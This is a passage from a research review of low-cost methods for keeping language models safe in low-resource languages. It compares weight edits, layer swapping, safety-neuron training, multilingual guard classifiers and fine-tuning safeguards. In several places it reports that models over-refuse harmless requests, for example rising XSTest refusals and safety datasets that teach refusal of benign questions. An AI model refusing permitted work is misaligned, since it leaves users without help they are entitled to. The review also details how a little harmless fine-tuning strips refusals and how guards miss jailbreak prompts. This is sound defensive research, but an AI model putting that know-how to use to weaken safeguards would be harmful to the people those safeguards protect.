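MPO did better than the edit on average in all five Qwen models, while the edit did better in both Llama models. Combining the two methods usually gave the fewest unsafe answers, so the edit seems most useful as an addition to training. In Hebrew, the two Llama models gave six and seven more unsafe answers after the edit, though these increases could be due to chance.

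A guard model counted the unsafe answers, so an edit that made the Bengali answers less coherent could also have lowered the count. Scores in maths and general knowledge mostly changed little, and the largest drops were about two points.

### Swapping layers between two models

Developers who adapt a model to their own language often fine-tune it on ordinary instructions, which can weaken its refusals. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tried to restore them by combining two fine-tuned copies of the same model. They trained one copy, the language expert, on 70,000 to 80,000 instruction examples in the target language and the other, the safety expert, on 2,000 English safety examples.

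The method measures how much each layer's weights changed in each copy, as a share of that copy's total change. The combined model usually takes each layer from the copy where that share is larger. For example, a layer that accounts for 3.5% of the safety expert's change but 3.0% of the language expert's comes from the safety expert. If the shares differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, the method averages the two sets of weights. A finer version makes this choice separately for the two main parts of each layer.

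Shin and Hwang tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Two LLM judges scored the answers to MultiJail prompts. Each cell gives the unsafe rate according to Gemma 3 27B, then according to Qwen3Guard:

| Model and language | Original | Language expert | Combined model | Safety expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 37.8% / 36.1% | 57.9% / 54.8% | 12.8% / 11.8% | 11.8% / 12.4% |
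| Llama, Bengali | 42.8% / 36.6% | 50.0% / 36.9% | 31.2% / 24.8% | 20.0% / 16.6% |
| Llama, Telugu | 47.4% / 42.8% | 49.3% / 41.8% | 32.6% / 24.5% | 31.5% / 24.9% |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9% / 14.7% | 58.5% / 17.8% | 48.8% / 13.6% | 33.4% / 10.3% |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 72.9% / 27.2% | 73.4% / 27.9% | 74.3% / 29.9% | 75.8% / 31.4% |

For Llama, the combined model was much safer than the language expert in Korean and somewhat safer in the other languages. Its average unsafe rate across the four languages was 31.4% according to the Gemma judge, compared with 53.9% for the language expert. In Swahili, swapping didn't help Qwen3, whose safety expert was no safer than the original.

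The two judges nearly agree in Korean but differ by 41 points on the original Llama's Swahili answers, possibly because they treat incoherent answers differently. Whatever the reason, the Swahili rates are a poor measure of how often the model gives usable harmful answers.

The safety expert alone was usually at least as safe as the combined Llama model, so swapping layers mainly makes sense for a developer who needs to keep what the language expert learned. Both experts still have to be trained, so Shin and Hwang's description of the method as training-free applies only to the final merge.

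### Training only shared safety neurons or pathways

Two 2026 studies from overlapping teams kept ordinary supervised fine-tuning but limited it to the parts of the model most involved in English refusals.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in the attention components. They estimated how much each neuron affected the model's output on 802 harmful prompts paired with refusals and on 1,000 ordinary prompts paired with answers. They kept the top 3% for the harmful prompts, except those also in the top 3% for the ordinary ones. They did this in each language to find which safety neurons it shared with English. The model tended to be safer in languages that shared more of them.

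To increase that overlap, they translated the 802 prompts and refusals into the other languages and trained only the English safety neurons, which make up 0.51% to 0.57% of a model's parameters, on all of them. They expected prompts in the other languages to then activate more of these neurons. They tested English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. On MultiJail, Llama 3.1 8B's average attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 2.2%.

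Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that single neurons are the wrong unit because a refusal depends on signals passing from layer to layer. They looked for pairs of safety neurons in neighbouring layers where both are often active together on harmful prompts, or where changing the first strongly affects the second. These pairs form safety pathways. They trained only the neurons on the English pathways, again using translated refusals.

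The tests also included Swahili, where Llama's rate fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, and from 37.8% to 5.7% on MultiJail. In Bengali, the rate fell from 40.1% to 2.1% on AdvBench-x and from 49.5% to 10.8% on MultiJail.

Both studies also trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons or pathways on the same data, which tests whether the choice of location matters. These are Llama's average results on MultiJail:

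| Training | Neuron study | Pathway study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Random neurons or pathways | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| LoRA | 33.1% | 5.9% |
| All weights | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Selected neurons or pathways | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Choosing neurons or pathways at random achieved about 63% of the improvement in the first study and 85% in the second. For Llama, most of the benefit therefore came from training on translated refusals, and searching for safety neurons or pathways added less.

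The LoRA results conflict. The neuron study lists the same LoRA rates for Gemma as for Llama on both benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. In the pathway study, LoRA matched pathway training for Gemma, was one point worse for Llama, and was much worse for Qwen3, though the paper gives inconsistent starting rates for Qwen3. A small team that already uses LoRA may therefore lose little by training on the same translated refusals without the search.

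The languages in the training data mattered more. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the safety neurons only on English refusals, Llama became safer, but the attack success rate against Gemma on MultiJail rose from 10.9% to 23.5%. Miao and colleagues found that English-only training made Gemma safer, but less than multilingual training did.

Both methods also worked in some languages left out of training. When Bengali was left out of the neuron training, Llama's Bengali rates still fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on the two benchmarks. In the pathway study, Gemma's average rate on MultiJail in five left-out languages, including Nepali, fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Neither team left out Swahili, and the only African language left out was Afrikaans, which is closely related to Dutch, so these tests don't show what would happen in other African languages.

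### What these methods depend on

All of these methods require the model's weights, so they can't help a developer who only has access to a commercial model through its provider. The gate also needs serving software that can change activations during generation. Its protection disappears if someone runs the same model without the gate, whereas an edited model keeps its changes wherever it runs.

The amount and kind of data needed in the target language varies greatly:

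| Method | Data in the target language | Least-resourced languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot gate | 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts | Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Soteria | Five simple tasks | Bengali, Tamil, Telugu |
| Sparse weight editing | Harmful and harmless prompts | Bengali, Hebrew |
| Layer swapping | 70,000–80,000 ordinary instructions | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu |
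| Shared neurons | 802 harmful prompts with refusals | Afrikaans, Bengali, Nepali |
| Shared pathways | 802 harmful prompts with refusals | Afrikaans, Bengali, Nepali, Swahili |

All six languages listed for the gate are below the 0.1% threshold in Common Crawl. The studies of weight changes also include some languages below it, such as Swahili, but none covers Amharic, Yoruba, Hausa or Somali.

The methods also depend on what the model can already do. If it rarely refuses in English, there is little refusal behavior to transfer. If it understands the target language poorly, its harm signal may be too weak to use. Even with the gate, Qwen refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic. Adding the English direction prevented only about half of the failures in Bashkir and Tajik.

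Zhang, Xie and colleagues warn that using English as the reference for other languages also carries over English-language ideas of what is harmful. A request that is dangerous only in a local context may not trigger the English signal.

The evidence is least certain about how these methods affect responses to harmless requests. The main tests of Soteria, weight editing and layer swapping measured abilities such as knowledge and maths, but not whether the models refused harmless requests more often. The neuron study gives only a few examples of harmless requests that the trained model answered. Miao and colleagues measured refusals on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate fell slightly for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. They report only one figure per model, so the results don't show whether a Swahili speaker would be refused more often than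 an English speaker.

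## Separate safety classifiers as a cheap outer layer

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks text for harm. It doesn't need the main model's weights, so it also works with commercial models. The guard can check each prompt before it reaches the main model, and the service refuses any request the guard labels harmful. It can also check each answer before it reaches the user, which can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent. Many services do both.

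Most recent guards are themselves language models. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 7-billion-parameter chat model into a guard for Southeast Asian languages. The guard receives a list of forbidden categories and the user's message, and its reply must begin with "safe" or "unsafe". Before fine-tuning, the chat model caught only 15% of harmful prompts with these instructions. LoRA training on 14,800 examples, using two consumer graphics cards, raised this to 97%.

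A separate safety classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so it can't cause the losses in maths or fluency that some safety training causes. A small team can also replace the main model and keep the classifier, or retrain the classifier when new slang appears.

### Error rates in everyday traffic

A guard's detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Many papers report precision instead, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. They often combine precision P with the detection rate D in an F1 score:

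F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

Precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. The SEALGuard test set had 97,011 harmful prompts and 169,433 harmless ones, so 36% were harmful. The guard detected 97.2% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 98.9%, which means it flagged about 94,300 harmful prompts and about 1,050 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

Most services probably receive far less harmful traffic than that. The table applies Shan and colleagues' results to 100,000 prompts, using a made-up harmful share of 1%. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision in the same way.

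| Guard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts that pass (of 1,000) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 99,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard | 97% | 0.6% | 28 | about 610 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 1.2% | 510 | about 1,200 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 1.8% | 690 | about 1,700 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 46% | 550 | about 45,000 |

In this traffic, 39% of the prompts that SEALGuard blocks are harmless, compared with 1% in the test. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, that share would rise to 86%. Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest of Meta's guards here, flags harmful and harmless prompts about equally often, so it distinguishes them no better than chance.

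The main model can still refuse a harmful prompt that the guard misses. Aziz and colleagues measured an average refusal rate of 44% for harmful prompts in low-resource languages. At that rate, the model would fail to refuse about 286 of the 510 prompts that Llama Guard 3 8B missed. The number would be higher if the guard and the model tended to fail on the same prompts.

SEALGuard would probably do worse in real use than in its tests. Its harmless prompts came from a dataset of ordinary instructions and its harmful ones from other datasets, so the guard may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. The training and test prompts also came from the same sources, and Google Translate produced all the non-English versions. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which Balani and Panda found much harder to classify, could raise the false-alarm rate considerably.

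### Translating into English before classifying

Perhaps the cheapest safety classifier for a new language is an English one with a translator in front of it. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this on toxic comments and hate speech in 17 languages. They compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best available classifier that read the original text but hadn't been trained on similar data. Translation gave the higher AUC in 13 of the 16 languages where they could compare the two.

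Four of those 13 wins mean little because both approaches did worse than guessing. These were in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where AUCs after translation were 0.44 to 0.49. All four languages came from one dataset, which also gave scores below 0.5 in Hindi, so bad labels may be the cause. The other nine wins were in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Thai, which all have plenty of text online.

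Among languages with very little text, translation gave an encouraging result only in Amharic, where it reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on Amharic data. But this result comes from a single set of 1,501 texts and is an exception to the general pattern. With the classifiers held fixed, translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation systems. A developer working in Tajik or Twi should therefore expect less from translation than one working in Turkish.

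Some toxic comments also never reached the classifier because Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate them. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language. This training improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but sometimes worsened it in low-resource ones. Bell and colleagues also tried Llama as the classifier, but a small English toxicity classifier did better on the same translations in six of the seven lower-resource languages.

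All these tests used toxic comments, and a polite request for help with fraud may contain nothing that a toxicity classifier would detect. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation is especially likely to distort dialect and mixed-language text.

### Guards trained on translated data

Developers who translate a guard's training data once don't have to translate every message when the service is running. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guards in three sizes on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three-quarters of the examples were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots. The guards label whether the prompt and the answer are harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

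On the team's own test, the 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 87% for harmful prompts, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 3. Bad translations in the training data seem to have done little damage, since removing them didn't reliably improve the results. But the 17 languages include no African language, and the smallest are ones like Czech and Swedish. Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), and only Hindi and Thai are from outside Europe.

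In *CultureGuard* (2025), Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to make translated data fit the target culture. One language model found English examples tied to a particular culture, and another replaced their names, festivals, foods and idioms with local equivalents. The team then translated the examples with Google Translate, translated them back into English, and discarded any whose safety label had changed. This produced 386,661 examples in nine languages without human annotators.

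Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 across eight tests from 81.7% to 82.8%. Adding synthetic attack prompts and the quality filter brought it to 84.2%, about one point above PolyGuard. An earlier English-only guard built on the same base model scored 64.2%, so most of the benefit came from having any multilingual data at all. CultureGuard's licence allows commercial use. The NVIDIA researchers who built it say PolyGuard may be harder to use commercially because GPT-4o produced some of its labels.

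Joshi, Paul and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested the guards in 17 languages, including some they had not been trained on. F1 for prompts rose from 79.1% with two training languages to 84.3% with four, but only to 85.3% with twelve. A few well-chosen languages may therefore be enough to cover many others. But the test languages outside the nine-language dataset, such as Italian, Korean, Finnish and Hebrew, were not low-resource, so the claim that CultureGuard supports over 20 languages is not evidence that it works in Yoruba or Khmer.

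### Small datasets and local text

Singapore's government technology agency took almost the opposite approach with *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which it trained on only 26,207 texts, most of them real comments from Singaporean forums. OpenAI's embedding model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and a 3.2-megabyte classifier sorts those lists by type and severity of harm. Retraining the classifier takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 for the same task took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics card. The fine-tuned model did four points better on a Singlish benchmark and slightly worse on the team's own test.

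Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, close to the 81.5% from combining them with public English datasets, which gave 45.3% on their own. Unlike the PolyGuard team, Tan and colleagues found that adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil versions of the comments lowered the scores, so they left them out. The translating model had apparently softened the insults or missed the context.

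The final guard was trained on English and Singlish and relied on the embeddings to generalize to other languages. That worked well for Malay and Chinese but less well for Tamil, where the guard's F1 on the RabakBench benchmark was 66.6%. On the same Tamil texts, Google's commercial filter scored 73.4% and Llama Guard 4 73.0%. The method is therefore cheap only where someone else has built embeddings that handle the language.

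ConsistentGuard used even less data. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it did better than larger classifiers after training on 1,000 examples. Training starts with SFT on the task, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage longer and more varied reasoning, and ends with a stage that makes the reasoning consistent across languages. Developers can read the reasoning to see why the guard blocked something, but generating it takes longer than generating a one-word label. The few-shot gate described earlier needs only 64 prompts in the target language, but it also requires access to the main model's weights.

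### Cultural topics in Southeast Asia

Guards that do well on translated benchmarks often do much worse on local subjects. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers, all approved by native speakers of Southeast Asian languages. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their own guard with others. As an example of a cultural failure, they describe a leading guard that let through a prompt assuming all Indonesians are Muslim.

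The table shows results on the part of the benchmark about generating content on cultural topics. The scores are AUPRC, which averages precision over all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores about the percentage of test items that are harmful.

| Guard | Prompts, English | Prompts, Southeast Asian languages | Answers, English | Answers, Southeast Asian languages |
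|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-12B | 59.7 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 58.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.2 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.4 | 44.1 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 53.8 | 41.0 | 67.9 | 61.4 |
| LionGuard 2 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 40.3 |

No guard scored above 62 on these prompts even in English, so language is only part of the problem, and perfect translation wouldn't solve it. PolyGuard and Llama Guard scored another 11 to 13 points lower in other languages. On the benchmark's other set of cultural prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 98.7 in English and 98.0 in the regional languages. The two sets may contain different shares of harmful prompts, which affects AUPRC, but a developer who looked only at the second set would miss the weakness on the first.

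SEA-Guard outperforms the much larger ShieldGemma slightly on prompts and by a wide margin on answers. It achieved this by training on 870,000 generated examples in each language, far more than a small team would normally produce. Native speakers checked a sample and found that 8% of the examples were both poorly written and poorly labelled. Most of these were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English. Tasawong and colleagues left out Khmer and Lao because they had no benchmark for them.

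### Guards in African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions that 155 African professionals, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate put everything into African languages, and each guard had to decide whether the chatbot had broken the rules. These are the F1 scores:

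| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general model) | 96.2% | 77.3% | 69.7% |
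| DeepSeek 3.1 (general model) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

If half of the conversations break the rules, as the design suggests, a guard that flagged every conversation would score 67%. CultureGuard does no better than that when everything is in an African language, and PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard do worse. All three are at a disadvantage because they were trained on fixed categories of harm, while this test uses specific rules, such as how to handle a question about maternal health. This mismatch lowers their English scores too, but it can't explain why Qwen3Guard lost more than 20 points when the language changed.

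DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accept written rules. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer should probably keep the rules in English, since translating them lowered the larger version's score by nearly 30 points. A separate guard may not be necessary, since Llama 3.1 8B, the general model from which NVIDIA made CultureGuard, did better than CultureGuard in every column.

Weak translation makes these scores uncertain and probably too favourable. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only conversations and rules that scored above 70% on an automatic quality check, a threshold they set with four native speakers who each read 20 examples. This left 98 of 388 test items in Igbo. The team dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, because its translations scored so badly on the check.

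*AfriGuard* has more human checking. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (October 2026) had a language model write scenarios set in particular African countries, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and annotators corrected the machine translations into ten languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Twi and Wolof. Because the safe and unsafe prompts share a scenario, a guard can't separate them by topic.

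Nearly half of the existing guards had an F1 of 53.1% or less on this test, where random guessing would score about 50%. As in UbuntuGuard, general language models did better than specialised guards. The project also provides 948 to 980 training prompts per language and a larger synthetic set. Guards trained on this data performed about as well as models up to 30 times their size. Azime and colleagues also trained classifiers that recognise refusals in these languages, and these performed 43.9% better on average than existing ones. A developer could use them to test a model in Hausa without relying on a list of English refusal phrases.

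### Delay, cost and unguarded copies

A guard model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, as much as a main model of the same size. It needs less computation per message because it generates only a few words. Users notice checks on answers more than checks on prompts, because the service has to hold back text until the guard has checked it.

LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens a second without batching, so it takes about a third of a second to check a 100-token prompt and two seconds to check a 600-token answer. The call to OpenAI's embedding service takes up nearly all of that time. The developer also has to pay for each call, send users' messages to OpenAI, and may need to retrain the classifier if OpenAI changes the embeddings.

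Speakers of some languages would wait longer for a guard's check. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) cites research showing that the same exchange can cost up to 5.6 times as much in a non-Latin script because models split the text into more tokens. If a guard's running time grew at the same rate, a check that took a third of a second in English would take nearly two seconds.

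Smaller guards reduce these costs but often lose accuracy outside English. On MultiJail, PolyGuard's 0.5-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 94% in English but 74% in other languages, while the 7-billion version had 94% and 86%. SEALGuard's 1.5-billion-parameter version scored less than one point below its 7-billion version, but this was on SEALGuard's own test, which was probably easy.

A guard protects a service only while the operator keeps it on. A company that offers an open-weight Swahili model through its own website can run every message through a guard. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without one, and the developer can only recommend using one. For developers who release weights, a guard can therefore supplement the model's own refusals but can't replace them.

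## What fine-tuning does to inherited safety, and cheap ways to keep it

Small developers who start from an open-weight chat model usually train it further to teach it a task or a language. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful.

### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful requests and no refusals. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in English, and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge:

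| Model and training | Attack success: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples | MMLU: before / 100 examples / 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% / 75.4% / 71.2% | 68.6% / 55.0% / 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 68.6% / 68.2% / 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% / 63.6% / 57.9% | 74.3% / 69.7% / 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% | 74.3% / 74.2% / 71.7% |

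Training all the weights on 100 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, raised the rate to 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. Llama's MMLU score after 5,000 examples seems too low to fit that description, since it is close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would notice that this model was broken and probably wouldn't release it. The LoRA result for Llama is more worrying in practice. The model's knowledge score fell by only three points after 5,000 examples, so it would still seem to work well, but it gave harmful answers to almost half of the harmful requests.

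Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave little protection. The team trained two more copies of Llama, one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000, and the attack success rate fell to 0% for both. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, their rates rose to 24.5% and 11.0%, both higher than the ordinary chat model's 2.4%. A model with a 0% rate before fine-tuning may therefore still lose its refusals afterward.

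Filtering the task data doesn't solve the problem either. When the team trained all of Llama's weights on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, the attack success rate was 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

All these tests were in English, but Lemofouet and colleagues report evidence that teaching a model a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when the training data is harmless.

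### Why refusal fails first

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to first represent it as harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. Guo and colleagues call the second step safety routing. They argue that harmless fine-tuning mostly leaves the representation intact but disrupts the routing in the last layers. Aziz and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for failures in low-resource languages.

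Sharpness measures how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the probability of a given answer. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness of refusals in part of the last layer rose to 11.2 times its earlier value, while the sharpness of answers to science questions rose to only 1.2 times. Small further changes to the weights could therefore disturb refusals much more than science answers.

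The team also applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which words each layer favoured. They calculated a margin:

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the safety-trained model, the scores of refusal words overtook those of compliance words near the output, so the model refused. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the model no longer refused.

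Next, the team copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in margin this restored:

effect = (margin after copying − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

For instance, if the fine-tuned margin were −4 and the safe one 6, a margin of 1 after copying would be an effect of 50%. Copying the last layer's activation had an effect of 96.9%. Guo and colleagues take this as proof that the last layer causes the failure, but the test can't show that. The output step uses only the last layer's activation, so copying it would transfer the safe model's choice of words whichever layer was damaged.

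Recovery tests provide better evidence that the signal survives. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which requires no training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy of Llama with the most safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 safety examples.

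The recovery results don't show how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. The team tested the models' general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer well even if it has become too cautious in conversation. Ten examples may also restore much less in a language where the harm signal was already weak.

### LoRA, IA3 and trained prompts

Small developers can choose among several cheap training methods. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues compared LoRA with three others in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025). IA3 trains even fewer numbers than LoRA and uses them to strengthen or weaken signals inside each layer. Prompt-Tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns artificial tokens that the system places before every message. P-Tuning is a more flexible version of Prompt-Tuning.

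The team applied these methods to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 20,800 examples from one of two public conversation datasets. Of the 264 resulting models, ten failed to run properly and 19 could barely hold a conversation, so the analysis covers the other 235. A guard model judged their answers to HEx-PHI.

On average, the share of safe answers fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. LoRA and IA3 usually preserved or slightly improved safety, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning more often reduced it. P-Tuning lowered the average score in all 11 categories of harm. It was also the least predictable method, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.1 for IA3.

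The choice of model mattered too:

| Model | Safe answers before fine-tuning | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9% | Little change |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1% | Decline in all 11 categories |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | Slight improvement |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | Large changes in both directions |

Mistral's documentation mentions no specific safety training, so the model had little safety to lose and a lot of room to improve. LoRA and IA3 often improved its safety, but they may be less protective for a model that already refuses well than these results suggest.

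The learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the choice between SFT and DPO had no consistent effect on average safety, but results varied less with DPO. In another 96 models trained on programming examples, safety fell by a statistically significant amount. LoRA and IA3 again did better than the two prompt-based methods.

LoRA looks safer here than in the study by Guo and colleagues, where 5,000 examples raised Llama's attack success rate to 44.8%. The teams used different versions of Llama, different data and different judges. Guo and colleagues also used a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 4, which allows larger changes to the model. LoRA is a sensible default, but a developer can't assume it will protect refusals.

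### Mixing in refusals

The simplest protection is to add some safety examples to the new training data. Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small number of these examples could preserve safety, but too many made models refuse harmless requests, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025). Bianchi's team built a set of 2,483 examples by rewriting attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming data as instructions and having a language model write safe answers.

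Pham and colleagues tested which of these examples work best. A classifier first sorted them into four types:

| Request | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Declining to explain how to steal from a shop |
| Harmful | Safe answer | Discussing a prejudiced question without endorsing it |
| Harmless | Refusal | Declining to explain the law on robbery |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | Offering to help with cooking |

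When the researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Examples of the third type are mistakes that teach a model to over-refuse, so a dataset labelled "safe" can contain examples that a developer should remove.

The researchers then had a language model label each example by category of harm, kept only the refusals of harmful requests, and drew equally from every category. They added these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA. The table compares the attack success rates with those for safety examples chosen at random:

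| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most at 100 to 150 examples. With 500, it made less than one point of difference. Adding examples also worked better than selecting them carefully, since 250 random examples gave a lower rate than 150 selected ones. In English, where refusal examples are cheap, a developer can use a few hundred. Selection would matter more in a language where someone has to write or correct each example.

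Pham and colleagues claim in their abstract that adding 0.05% more data reduced harm by up to 41%. Their tables show a reduction of that size with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000 but still very little data. In a separate test, they used GPT-4o mini to write about 3,000 refusals for $0.70.

The main experiment seems to have used the pretrained version of Llama 2, so it shows how quickly a model learns to refuse, not how well it keeps refusals it already had. A smaller test suggests that existing refusals help. With 100 balanced refusals, the harm score was 1.57 for the pretrained version of Llama 3 and 0.70 for the chat version, on a scale from 0 to 4.

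Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose with the number of safety examples. Adding harmless questions with helpful answers might limit this, as it did when Lim and colleagues trained a model on Singlish, but Pham and colleagues didn't test that combination. All their benchmarks were in English.

### Selecting from a larger safety dataset

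A national project that trains its own model needs thousands of safety examples instead of hundreds. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, tried to reduce the computing cost by choosing the most useful examples from an existing dataset. Their method gives each example i an adjustable score w and converts the scores into shares:

share of example i = e^(w_i) / sum of e^(w) over all examples

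If three examples score 1, 0 and 0, their shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. The method takes a trial training step, weighting each example by its share, and then simulates a small loss of safety. It checks how well the model still does on separate validation examples and raises the scores of the training examples that helped. After many rounds, the developer keeps the highest-scoring training examples.

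Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and trained the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B on them. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmless maths problems. Afterwards, 55.7% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 57.5% when the safety training used all 11,604 examples and 59.7% when it used 5,000 chosen at random.

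The choice of dataset had a far larger effect. With another collection, RepNoise-Refusal, the rates were 2.2% for 2,500 selected examples, 2.3% for all 5,018 and 3.4% for a random half. Judging by its name, this dataset probably contains much more consistent refusals. That would fit Pham and colleagues' further finding that replacing the answers in BeaverTails with refusals lowered attack success at every sample size they tried.

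Selecting examples also takes computing time. Safety training took 1.3 hours with the selected BeaverTails examples instead of 3.0, but the selection took 3.9 hours. Developers therefore save time only from the third model onwards, unless they download the selection the team has published. A small developer would gain more by starting with a good set of refusals. These tests were also in English.

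### Adding back a safety vector

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can try to repair it without more training. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, did this with a safety vector, the difference between the weights of a safe model and those of a less safe version of the same model. Their method, RESTA, adds part of this difference to the fine-tuned weights:

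repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ · (safe weights − less safe weights)

They set γ to 0.5. Suppose one weight is 0.80 in the safe model, 0.60 in the less safe one and 0.66 after fine-tuning. The repaired weight is 0.66 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.76. The same calculation applies to every weight, so it takes little time and needs no data once the vector exists.

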